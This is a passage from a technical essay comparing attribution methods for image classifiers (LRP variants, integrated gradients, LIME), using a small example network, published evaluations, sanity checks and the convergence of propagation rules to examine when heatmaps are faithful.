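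Almost every trained classifier has biases, if only because batch normalization introduces some. Ancona and colleagues observe that the output for an all-zero image is often close to zero anyway. This supports using zero as a baseline, but it doesn't imply that the two maps will match. The biased example network outputs exactly 0 for a black image, yet its two maps differ because h₁ is off for the darker half of the path.

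Preprocessing can also make the methods give different answers. If it maps the average color to zero, gradient times input multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from that color, while integrated gradients with a black baseline multiplies them by the difference from black. The proof that the methods agree also fails when the output being explained is a probability, because doubling the logits does not double the probabilities.

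### LIME on a linear model

The result for LIME needs a linear model, f(x) = Σᵤ wᵤxᵤ, where u runs over the pixels. Let x̄ be the picture with every region filled in, and let zⱼ be 1 if a copy keeps region j and 0 if it does not. A pixel u in region j then has the value x̄ᵤ + zⱼ(xᵤ − x̄ᵤ), and the model's output for the copy is

f(x̄) + Σⱼ zⱼ · Σ wᵤ(xᵤ − x̄ᵤ),

where the inner sum covers the pixels of region j. This is already a linear function of the zⱼ. A surrogate with these inner sums as its coefficients makes no error on any copy, so no weighting of the copies can favor a different one. If the sample contains enough different masks, least squares finds these coefficients exactly, and only the small ridge penalty shifts them.

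Garreau and Mardaoui checked the formula on a handwritten digit, using a linear model whose weights increased toward the lower right corner. Five runs of LIME matched it. One region in that corner scored zero despite its large weights because its pixels and the fill were all black.

For a linear model with weights wᵤ, integrated gradients gives each pixel wᵤ(xᵤ − x̄ᵤ) when the baseline is x̄, the fill LIME uses for hidden regions. The sum of these values over a region equals LIME's coefficient for that region. LRP-0 gives each pixel wᵤxᵤ, so all three methods agree on every region if the baseline and the fill are zero.

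A deep network is nonlinear over the range of images that LIME uses. Even without biases, it is linear only along each straight line from black, where all pixels brighten in proportion. LIME leaves that line when it masks one region and keeps another. In the example network, masking x₁ switches h₁ off, which uniform darkening cannot do unless the network has a bias.

### The example network in one table

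The table shows the maps for the image (2, 1, 1). LIME again treats each pixel as a region and gives all eight masks equal weight.

| Method | Images it uses | Scores, no bias (output 3) | Scores, bias −0.5 (output 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the image | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Removing one pixel at a time | the image and three masked copies | 1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, 1 |
| LRP-0, gradient times input | the image | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
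| z-plus rule | the image | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | the line from black to the image | 2, 0, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, white baseline | the line from white to the image | 0, 0, −1 | 0, −0.5, −1 |
| LIME, black fill | all eight masked copies | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 |
| LIME, average-color fill | eight copies identical to the image | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

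LRP-0 and the z-plus rule differ at h₁, where z-plus drops the contribution of −1 from x₂. LRP-0 and integrated gradients differ only when the bias makes h₁ become active partway along the path from the baseline to the input. LIME and integrated gradients differ because LIME also samples images in which x₂ is present and x₁ is absent.

x₃ scores 1 in every row that doesn't use a white or average-color reference, because it feeds only h₂, which responds linearly to every image these methods use. In these rows, the scores differ only for the two pixels that feed h₁, the unit that can switch off.

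Integrated gradients and LIME agree in the last column by coincidence. If the bias is changed to −0.2, h₁ is on for 80% of the path and integrated gradients gives (1.6, 0.2, 1), while LIME gives (1.3, 0.5, 1). Two methods that work differently can produce the same map for one network and different maps for a slightly altered one, so matching maps are weak evidence that either is right.

### LIME against summed integrated gradients

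The linear result can be extended to real networks as an approximation. Garreau and Mardaoui replace the network with a linear function whose weights are the network's gradients averaged between the filled-in image and the original. For this function, LIME's formula gives each region the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. How well this sum predicts LIME's actual output depends on how close the network is to linear.

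To find out, they explained 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10 with each of four networks, and 1,000 larger photographs with each of three. Both methods used the same regions, the same fill and the same class. The overlap in the table is the number of regions that both methods ranked in their top five (or ten), divided by the number that at least one method ranked there.

| Network | Images | Layers | Overlap of top 5 | Overlap of top 10 |
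|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Small convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Medium convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Larger convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | photographs | 88 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | photographs | 121 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | photographs | 159 | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the methods share between two and three of their five regions. This is far more than chance, since two random sets of five regions out of 60 would overlap by about 0.05, but a user looking at both pictures will see different explanations. Where the chosen regions differed, they were often close together. The scores were quite different even when the top regions matched.

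The decline on CIFAR-10 supports the idea that the methods agree less as networks become less linear, since all four networks classified the same kind of images. The further drop on photographs is harder to interpret. Photographs have more regions to choose from, which lowers the overlap expected by chance. LIME's top regions also vary between runs, so part of the gap may be sampling noise. Garreau and Mardaoui did not measure this variation in this experiment or test which method was more faithful.

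### How often methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable. The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign, so the researchers based their measures of disagreement on these.

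They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They did not include LRP, although gradient times input can substitute for LRP-0 in ReLU networks.

One tabular dataset had seven features about criminal defendants, and the other had 20 about loan applicants. Gradient times input consistently agreed with integrated gradients, and the plain gradient with SmoothGrad, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The first pair measures composition because it multiplies by the input values, while the second leaves out that step and measures sensitivity. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

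The study's image experiments were much narrower than its general conclusion suggests. They used one classifier, ResNet-18, and 1,449 images that came with outlines, which served as regions. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME only with KernelSHAP, which also fits a linear surrogate to masked copies of the image. The two methods' rankings of regions had a correlation of 0.90. They compared the gradient methods only with each other, pixel by pixel. The correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, and other pairs disagreed about as much.

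The level of detail may explain the contrast, as Krishna and colleagues suggest, but the two comparisons also involved different methods, and no pair of methods was measured on both pixels and regions. The example network shows that switching from pixels to regions alone can have this effect. If x₁ and x₂ form one region and the network has no bias, then LRP-0, z-plus, integrated gradients from black and LIME with a black fill all give that region a score of 2 and x₃ a score of 1. The methods differed only in how they divided the 2 between x₁ and x₂.

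A second group of 25 people, from universities and companies, looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendant data and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition, which reflects plausibility rather than faithfulness. Of the 14 who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, only two proposed settling them by measuring faithfulness.

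The choice of method can also change conclusions about the classifiers. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the highlighted area stayed the same when three chest X-ray classifiers underwent further training. With LayerCAM, which weights a late layer's activations by their gradients, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201, with an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699. With the related Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 was more stable, with 0.690 against 0.643. The images were the same for both methods, and all three networks classified them correctly before and after the extra training. Neither method is one of the three compared here, but the reversal shows the risk of inferring a property of a network from one kind of map.

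### When a disagreement means something

Sarpong and Commey reply that much of the reported disagreement is not a sign of error. They again use the product x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Integrated gradients splits the output evenly from a baseline of (0, 0), but from (1, 0) it gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Both results are correct, because each explains the change from its own baseline, and only x₂ changes from the second. In their view, a disagreement is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path, a way of perturbing the image and a definition of an absent feature.

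This reply is right about baselines, and it rules out comparisons such as integrated gradients against SmoothGrad, which measure different things. Taken literally, though, it goes too far, because the path and the masks are what distinguish integrated gradients from LIME, and LRP has neither. If two methods shared every one of these choices, their results could differ in little except numerical error. It seems better to fix the choices that define the user's question and let the methods differ in how they answer it. The reply is also of limited help to someone who has two heatmaps and wants to know which pixels mattered, since neither heatmap shows which question it answers.

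Sarpong and Commey also propose a more practical procedure, which checks the output, the units, the reference and the numerical error before calling a disagreement real. For the three methods here, that means the following:

- Both maps must explain the same class and the same kind of output. Shrikumar and colleagues show how much this matters with two inputs of 100 whose sum passes through a sigmoid. Measured from zero, each input scores 0.25, but either one would score 0.5 if the other were absent. If the method explains the sum before the sigmoid, an input of 100 always scores 100.
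- The scores must refer to the same units. To compare LRP or integrated gradients with LIME, one adds up their signed pixel scores within LIME's regions. Taking absolute values first would count canceling contributions as importance.
- The baseline of integrated gradients and the fill color of LIME must be the same. LRP-0 has an implicit reference of zero on the network's own input scale, so a comparison that includes it needs zero for the other two as well.
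- Each method must be close to its own limit, with enough steps for integrated gradients and enough copies for LIME. A gap between methods is hard to interpret if it is no larger than the gap between two runs of LIME.

With these fixed, the proofs also show what a disagreement between methods implies about the network. If LRP-0 and integrated gradients differ on a ReLU network, some neuron must have switched on or off between the baseline and the image, or a different input to some pooling layer must have become the largest. If LIME and the summed integrated gradients differ, the network does not respond linearly to masking those regions. In the example without a bias, the gap between (2, 0, 1) and (1.5, 0.5, 1) is a sign that the effect of x₂ depends on x₁.

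## Whether using the network's own weights makes an explanation more faithful

A common argument for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is that it should reflect the classifier's computation more directly than LIME, because it uses the weights and activations that produced the prediction, while LIME fits a separate model to the classifier's outputs. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes propagation methods as "not oblivious to the model which they explain" and credits LRP's good explanations to its use of the model's structure together with suitable rules.

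LRP uses every weight and activation in the network, but only for one image. Integrated gradients also depends on the weights, through derivatives taken at many images. LIME uses only the classifier's outputs.

A method can use a network's weights and still explain the network unfaithfully. The flat rule, for example, follows the network's connections but ignores how strong they are. LIME never uses the weights directly, but every output it fits comes from running the whole network, so a change in any layer can change its map. LIME's errors have other causes, such as random sampling and unrealistic images. The argument for LRP therefore requires both that LRP uses the network's computation, which is true by construction, and that its map preserves the parts of that computation that matter, which depends on the rule.

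### Two networks that compute the same function

The example network without a bias computes a simple function. Pixel values are never negative, and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ is the larger of x₁ and x₂, so the output is max(x₁, x₂) + x₃. Swapping the roles of x₁ and x₂ gives a second network with the same output for every image:

h₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃)

f = h₁ + h₂

For the image (2, 1, 1), the hidden units have values 1 and 2 in the original network and 0 and 3 in the swapped one. Both networks output 3.

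| Method | Original network | Swapped network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| z-plus rule | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Flat rule | 0.5, 1.5, 1 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 1 |
| LIME, black fill, all eight masks | 1.5, 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 0.5, 1 |

The z-plus map changes because x₂ feeds an active unit in the original network but only an inactive one in the swapped network. Sundararajan and colleagues consider such a difference a defect because it violates implementation invariance. LIME satisfies that axiom because it uses only inputs and outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues add that LIME can still violate sensitivity, because all its perturbed copies of the input may lie in a region where the output is flat.

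Their own example is a pair of networks with a bias:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input, including an output of 1 at (3, 1). If LRP leaves the bias out of its denominators, it gives the maps (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. If each bias counts as an input with its own share, LRP-0 gives (3, −1) for both, because it then equals gradient times input, and the gradient depends only on the function. The objection therefore does not apply to this form of LRP-0 on ReLU networks, though it does apply to the rules that people normally use on photographs.

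Others accept the facts but deny that they reveal a defect. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) describes LRP as explaining a prediction "from a message-passing point of view", which the network's structure affects by design. On this view, the original and swapped networks process x₂ differently, so explanations of their computations should differ too.

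Which side is right depends on what the user wants to know. To predict how the classifier will respond to other images, a user needs to know only the function it computes, so a difference between the two maps is misleading. But a user who plans to shrink the network by removing neurons needs to know how it computes that function, because deleting h₁ lowers the output from 3 to 2 in the original network and has no effect in the swapped one.

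A heatmap gives even the second user only part of the answer, because the z-plus rule drops the negative contribution of x₂ and LRP-0 cancels it against the positive one.

The defense is weaker for products, which occur in the attention layers of newer networks. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examines an LRP rule that splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors. Suppose a network computes x₁x₂x₃ with values 2, 3 and 4, giving 24. If it multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one input to zero reduces the output to zero. In the paper's experiments on small digit classifiers with a simplified form of attention, the maps for the two orders of multiplication were not fully correlated. The order may be only a programmer's choice,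 so it is hard to see why an explanation of the prediction should depend on it.

The way a network is written also affects LRP explanations of ordinary image classifiers. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found that LRP could outperform every other method they tested at localization, but that this required carefully chosen rules and was sensitive to how the model was formulated. One remedy is canonization, which rewrites the network in a standard form before applying LRP, for example by merging batch normalization into the convolutions. Canonization removes differences that come from how a program groups consecutive linear steps. It would not help with the original and swapped networks, because neither has consecutive linear steps to merge.

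Sarpong and Commey argue that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for. That describes the dispute over implementation invariance quite well. But defending LRP as an account of the computation implies that the map should change when the computation changes, and researchers can test this.

### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down to the input, and comparing the saliency map at each stage with the original. They also randomized individual layers while keeping the others trained. They randomized the largest network, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. The others were small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

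A second test randomized the labels of the training images instead. The network memorized the random labels, reaching more than 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new ones. A map that looks the same for this network and a properly trained one cannot explain anything about the relationship between images and labels.

Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients but not LRP or LIME. They also tested gradient times input, so their results are relevant to LRP-0. The other methods they tested included the plain gradient, Grad-CAM (which weights the activations of a late layer by their gradients) and guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU.

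The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation produced nearly the same map even when the whole network was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using any model.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several stages of randomization, their maps still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score remained similar to the original. When the researchers kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. In the label test, the signs also changed, but the shape of the digit remained.

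The outline remains visible because both methods multiply by the pixel values, or by their difference from the baseline. A photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks somewhat like the photograph, especially if the background is black and so gets a score of zero. The scores still depend on what the network learned, but a viewer who looks only at the shape of the bright area may not notice. This is a reason to display the signs of the scores, but it doesn't show that integrated gradients ignores the weights.

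### Why the z-plus rule loses the later layers

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested LRP in *When Explanations Lie* and proved why some of its rules fail. The z-plus rule divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons in the layer below, in non-negative shares that add up to 1. Over many layers, this division averages away the differences between classes.

A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 3/4 of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 1/4 to the other. One class starts with all its relevance on the left neuron, and another with all of it on the right.

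| Layers passed | Class that starts on the left | Class that starts on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.5005, 0.4995 | 0.4995, 0.5005 |

After ten layers, the two maps are almost identical, although the classes had nothing in common at the start.

With signed shares, the gap between the two scores can grow. If each neuron passes on 3/2 and −1/2 of its relevance, which also add up to 1, the gap doubles at every layer. After ten layers, the first class has scores of 512.5 and −511.5. The scores still differ between the classes, but they are huge and nearly cancel. LRP-0 allows negative shares, which helps explain both why it keeps information about the class and why its maps are so noisy in deep networks.

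In general, the shares of each layer form a matrix, and the map is the product of these matrices applied to the starting relevance. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of nonnegative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one if the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The columns of the first matrix span a cone, and each further multiplication only mixes vectors inside this cone, which keeps shrinking toward a single direction. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the layers near the output can change the overall scale of the map or flip its sign, but not which pixels stand out.

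The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of layers, and convolutional layers mix relevance across the image more slowly because each one spreads it only to nearby positions. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured how far the convergence goes in practice, using 200 images for each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. They replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different random vectors, propagated both down to the first layer, and compared the directions of the results. A cosine similarity of 1 means the two results point the same way, so nothing above the starting layer can affect the pattern.

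Nearly all the modified rules tested reached at least 0.99. For z-plus, the median was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. The similarity between maps for the correct class and maps for a randomly chosen class was close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest.

The rules that escape all let positive and negative relevance interact:

- LRP-0 does not converge, since it equals gradient times input.
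- DeepLIFT does not converge either. When the researchers altered it so that positive and negative relevance could no longer influence each other, it did.
- The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, a common choice, still converges. With α = 5 and β = 4, the convergence is weaker on VGG-16 but still considerable on ResNet-50, and the maps are noisy.

Composite LRP avoids this convergence only partly. In VGG-16, it uses LRP-0 in the three fully connected layers near the output, where nothing converges, but convergence begins in the convolutional layers below. The later layers can still make whole areas of the map stronger or weaker, but they cannot change which details stand out inside an area. This fits the earlier result of Kohlbrenner and colleagues, whose composite maps separated the cat from the dog on the same network. The fur patterns in those maps may therefore show what the lower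 layers respond to rather than what made the network classify this cat as a "tiger cat".

ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer. On the backward pass, relevance goes through that layer and then through an averaging step that sends the same relevance to every location. The composite did not solve the problem in this network. Integrated gradients cannot fail in this way because it uses true gradients, and neither can LIME, because it uses only the network's outputs.

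Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most ImageNet pictures contain one main object, so a map that is the same for every class still highlights something sensible. People can also easily blame the network if a map looks odd. Sixt and colleagues add that the loss may not matter for some tasks. In brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, for example, local low-level features may be enough to predict the disease, and the picture contains little conflicting evidence.

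*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) is more sympathetic and argues that such maps represent the information in the image that the network used, and do not score the inputs. If so, a z-plus map could still help show what the network picked up from the image, but it would not explain why one class got a higher logit than another, which most people take an LRP heatmap to show.

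### Subtracting the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) had already noticed in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that z-plus maps hardly depend on the class. On three standard classifiers, they produced maps for each of the top three classes and for a combination of ten other classes chosen at random from the top 100. The maps for any one picture were almost identical.

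They blamed the pattern of active neurons and the inputs that win in max-pooling layers, which are the same for every class. Sixt and colleagues reject this diagnosis and blame the lack of negative relevance. Their evidence seems stronger, because gradient times input relies on the same active neurons and pooling choices but gives different maps for different classes.

The repair that Gu and colleagues propose is contrastive LRP. It computes an ordinary map R for the target class, and a second map R′ for an artificial opposite, such as "not a zebra". The final map keeps only the pixels where the first score is larger:

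R_contrastive = max(0, R − R′).

Contrastive LRP constructs the opposite of the target class in two ways. One divides the target class's logit evenly among all the other classes before propagating it. The other keeps the target class but reverses the sign of the weights that lead to it in the last layer. The opposite's map is then subtracted from the target's, and because both distribute the same total relevance, whatever they have in common cancels. On pictures with zebras and elephants, ordinary LRP highlighted both animals for both classes, while the contrastive maps highlighted only the animal that matched the target class.

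Contrastive maps no longer divide the logit among the pixels. R and R′ have the same total, so R − R′ sums to zero before the negative values are removed. The map therefore shows why the network favored "zebra" over the alternatives, but does not show how much each pixel contributed to the zebra score.

The two-neuron example shows a more serious limitation. After ten layers, subtracting the second class from the first gives about (0.001, −0.001), and removing the negative value leaves (0.001, 0). The result points to the correct neuron but keeps only a thousandth of the original relevance. Once software rescales the map for display, a viewer cannot tell this small remainder from strong evidence. Sixt and colleagues likewise conclude that contrastive LRP makes the maps depend more on the class but does not solve the underlying convergence.

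Gu and colleagues also covered a 9-by-9-pixel patch around each map's highest score and measured how much the activation for the correct class dropped, where a larger drop is better.

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
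| Contrastive LRP, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The repair improved LRP by at least 25% on AlexNet, but by only 4 to 5% on the deeper VGG-16. Guided backpropagation did best on VGG-16, although its maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized. So a method can evidently find a pixel that matters without depending much on what the network learned.

*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) modifies the idea of subtracting other classes. It gives an example in which the penalties from two other classes reduce a hidden neuron's relevance to zero and the wrong input gets the credit. It proposes a version based on the gradient of the softmax.

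In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. They keep a positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. They applied this method to both gradient times input and LRP. On VGG-19, their version of gradient times input became almost blank when they randomized the weights of any layer.

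Gupta and Arora's method, in which classes compete for each pixel, passes the randomization test largely because of that competition. In a random network with k classes, each class is equally likely to win a pixel, so the chosen class loses it with probability 1 − 1/k. With 1,000 classes, that removes 99.9% of the pixels. On the trained network, Gupta and Arora describe their maps as comparable in quality to those from ordinary gradient times input. A blank map for a random network is a useful warning sign, but it does not show that the map for the trained network has become more faithful.

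### What the randomization test rewards

The strongest reply to the randomization tests comes from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of LRP's inventors. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* compared two kinds of test on three ImageNet classifiers, using 1,000 images. One randomized the weights from the top layer down. The other blurred the highest-scoring regions of each image and measured how quickly the prediction weakened.

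The two tests gave nearly opposite rankings. LRP and guided backpropagation did badly when the weights were randomized, because their maps changed too little. When the researchers blurred regions, the same methods clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

Binder and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the first ranking, one of which is that it rewards noise. SSIM, the usual measure of similarity between maps, depends on how the scores in matching patches vary together. In two maps of unrelated random numbers, the scores don't vary together, so the maps' expected similarity is close to the minimum. A program that ignored the network and returned random numbers would therefore score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods may do well partly for the same reason.

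The other reason is that randomizing the top of a network leaves much of its behavior unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score both before and after randomization. Residual connections preserve even more of the network's behavior. When researchers randomized single layers of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated, because most of the signal had bypassed the random weights. The LRP maps correctly showed hardly any change.

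In any ReLU network, strongly active neurons tend to remain influential when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues prove that if one of two equally large groups of neurons is at least five times as active as the other, the less active group has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a neuron with random weights. Bright areas in a late layer will therefore usually stay bright in the map.

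Binder and colleagues also draw on other researchers' criticisms of the randomization test. Sundararajan and Taly had shown that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, and two other groups had found that the same method can pass or fail depending on the task and the model. Binder and colleagues still agree that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using randomization only to check whether the explanation changes, not to rank the methods whose explanations do.

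This is a convincing objection to rankings based on how much the maps change. It is weaker against the theorem of Sixt and colleagues, which does not depend on a similarity score or on random weights. Their test with random relevance vectors leaves the trained network intact, and noise cannot explain why the vectors end up pointing the same way. A method that fails this test has lost information about the layers above, though a noisy method could pass it without being faithful.

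The good results under blurring are compatible with this failure. In a picture with one main object, covering the object lowers the score for the correct class. A map can therefore do well by finding the object, even if it would highlight the same pixels for every other class. Occlusion tests on such pictures are useful, but they cannot show whether a map depends on the class.

### Comparing routes through the network

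A heatmap keeps only the total relevance that arrives at each pixel and discards the route it took. *Playing the Network Backward* therefore compares the routes. Its games assign a probability to every path from the output back through the network, so two networks with the same layout give two distributions over paths. The Hellinger distance between them is

H = √(1 − Σ √(p · q)),

where p and q are the probabilities of the same path in the two networks and the sum runs over all paths. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no path in common. A single backward pass is enough to calculate it exactly.

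The researchers repeated the top-down randomization of Adebayo and colleagues with this measure. The distance between routes rose sharply as soon as they randomized the first layer, then leveled off near the value for a fully random network. The maps changed much less. After the researchers randomized an entire vision transformer, the map from the standard alpha-beta rule still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, ignoring the sign, the highest of any method they tested. The correlation for LRP-epsilon on VGG-16 was 0.341. Across individual pictures, the distance between routes was almost unrelated to the similarity of the maps, with correlations between -0.19 and 0.19.

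LRP's backward calculation therefore depends on the trained weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the relevance is added up at the pixels. This supports the first step of the argument for LRP but not the second. The researchers accept this, writing that "the map-level failure stands".

The result is also less surprising than it appears, because the distance depends on how the neurons are numbered. Swapping the two hidden units of the example network, together with all their weights, leaves the function, the computation and the z-plus map unchanged. But the path from h₁ to x₁ now runs from h₂ to x₁, and the other two paths move in the same way, so the old and new distributions share no paths and the distance is 1. We have no reason to expect a network with random weights to use the same numbered neurons as a trained one, so a large distance does not prove that the paths capture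 anything the trained network learned.

Comparisons within one trained network, where each neuron keeps its position, give better evidence. On every type of network, the distance distinguished pairs of pictures of the same class from pairs of different classes for at least one of the two games the researchers tried. It also grew steadily as they added noise to a picture. These results suggest that the routes contain useful information, but a user who sees only a heatmap can't see it.

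### The LRP variants that support the claim

The table compares the main variants on the two properties. Its results for LRP-0 hold for ReLU networks in which each bias is treated as an input.

| Method | Same map for equivalent networks | Map depends on the layers near the output |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Yes | Yes |
| z-plus in every layer | No | Hardly at all |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) in every layer | No | Hardly at all |
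| Composite LRP on VGG-16 | No | Yes for whole areas, not for details |
| Composite LRP on ResNet-50 | No | Only weakly |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes |
| LIME | Yes | Yes, through the outputs |

LRP-0 is the rule most likely to reflect the whole computation behind a logit, and LRP-epsilon with a very small ε is nearly the same. But this is only weak support for propagation rules, because the LRP-0 map is just gradient times input and is just as noisy in deep networks.

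Using the network's own weights does not make an explanation more faithful when z-plus, or alpha-beta with the usual settings, is applied to every layer of a deep network. The resulting maps use those weights but contain very little information about the layers that separate one class from another. The gamma rule with a large γ should have the same problem as z-plus, though Sixt and colleagues did not test it.

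Composite LRP, the version mostly used on photographs, supports a limited form of the claim on networks like VGG-16. Its maps can reflect which areas of the picture supported the class, because the fully connected layers still distinguish between classes, but the fine detail within those areas is much less trustworthy. A user can check whether the maps depend on the class by producing them for two competing classes on the same picture. If they are nearly the same, they do not show why the network chose one class over the other, even though they were computed from the network's own weights.

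## From pixel scores to regions and objects

Composite LRP maps are more reliable about areas of an image than about the details inside them, so it makes sense to read them area by area. However, LRP outputs only one number per pixel, without region boundaries or labels. When someone reports that LRP "found the cat", they have seen that most of the red pixels lie on the cat and have supplied the outline and the label themselves.

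Integrated gradients also scores individual pixels rather than regions. LIME scores regions, but a segmentation algorithm defines them, not the classifier. Any statement about objects therefore depends on how the pixels were grouped.

### Two ways to group three pixels

The simplest score for a region is the sum of its pixels' scores. The table shows these sums for the example network without a bias and the image (2, 1, 1), for two ways of dividing the three pixels into two regions. Running LIME again with the two regions as its units gives the same scores as summing its pixel scores.

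| Method | Scores of {x₁, x₂} and {x₃} | Scores of {x₁} and {x₂, x₃} |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| LIME, black fill | 2, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| z-plus rule | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

As before, all four methods agree when x₁ and x₂ are in one region. In the second grouping, which separates them, LRP-0 and integrated gradients rank x₁ first, z-plus ranks the other region first, and LIME has a tie. LIME ties the regions because either one alone gives an output of 2 and both together give 3. Each region therefore adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, an average of 1.5.

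The choice of regions can create or remove a disagreement, even though the pixel maps stay the same. A researcher who picks the regions after seeing the maps could report either result.

Grouping can also hide cancellation. The region {x₁, x₂} would score 2 even if x₂ had no connection to the network, so the score does not show that x₂ lowers one hidden unit and raises the other. In a photograph, strong positive and negative scores within a region can sum to zero, making the region look as if it has no effect on the network's output.

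Dividing each region's total by its area changes the ranking again, because a sum favors large regions while an average favors small ones with a few strong pixels. In the first grouping, both regions average 1 per pixel, so {x₁, x₂} no longer scores higher.

### Summing and spreading relevance

LRP suits summation because of conservation. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, define the relevance of a region I as

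R_I = Σ_{i∈I} Rᵢ.

If the regions cover the image without overlapping, their scores add up to the logit, apart from what biases and stabilizing terms absorb. The region marked "dog" might then account for 60% of the logit, for example, although negative scores elsewhere can push a region's share above 100%. A person or a separate segmentation program still has to outline the regions.

Named regions also let researchers combine attributions from many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the attribution inside each named segment and then averages across images. In a controlled test with watermarked images, the average attribution was 0.0135 for the watermark, 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. These averages make a suspicious cue easy to spot, but researchers must decide how to treat images that lack a segment.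 Leaving them out shows how much a watermark matters when it is present, while counting them as zero also reflects how rare it is.

The other approach changes the propagation. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth*, choose a cut-off layer and apply the flat rule below it. Below the cut-off, the map depends only on each neuron's receptive field (the patch of the image that can affect it), so a higher cut-off makes the map coarser. The method needs convolutional layers, because a fully connected neuron receives input from the whole image and would spread its relevance across all of it.

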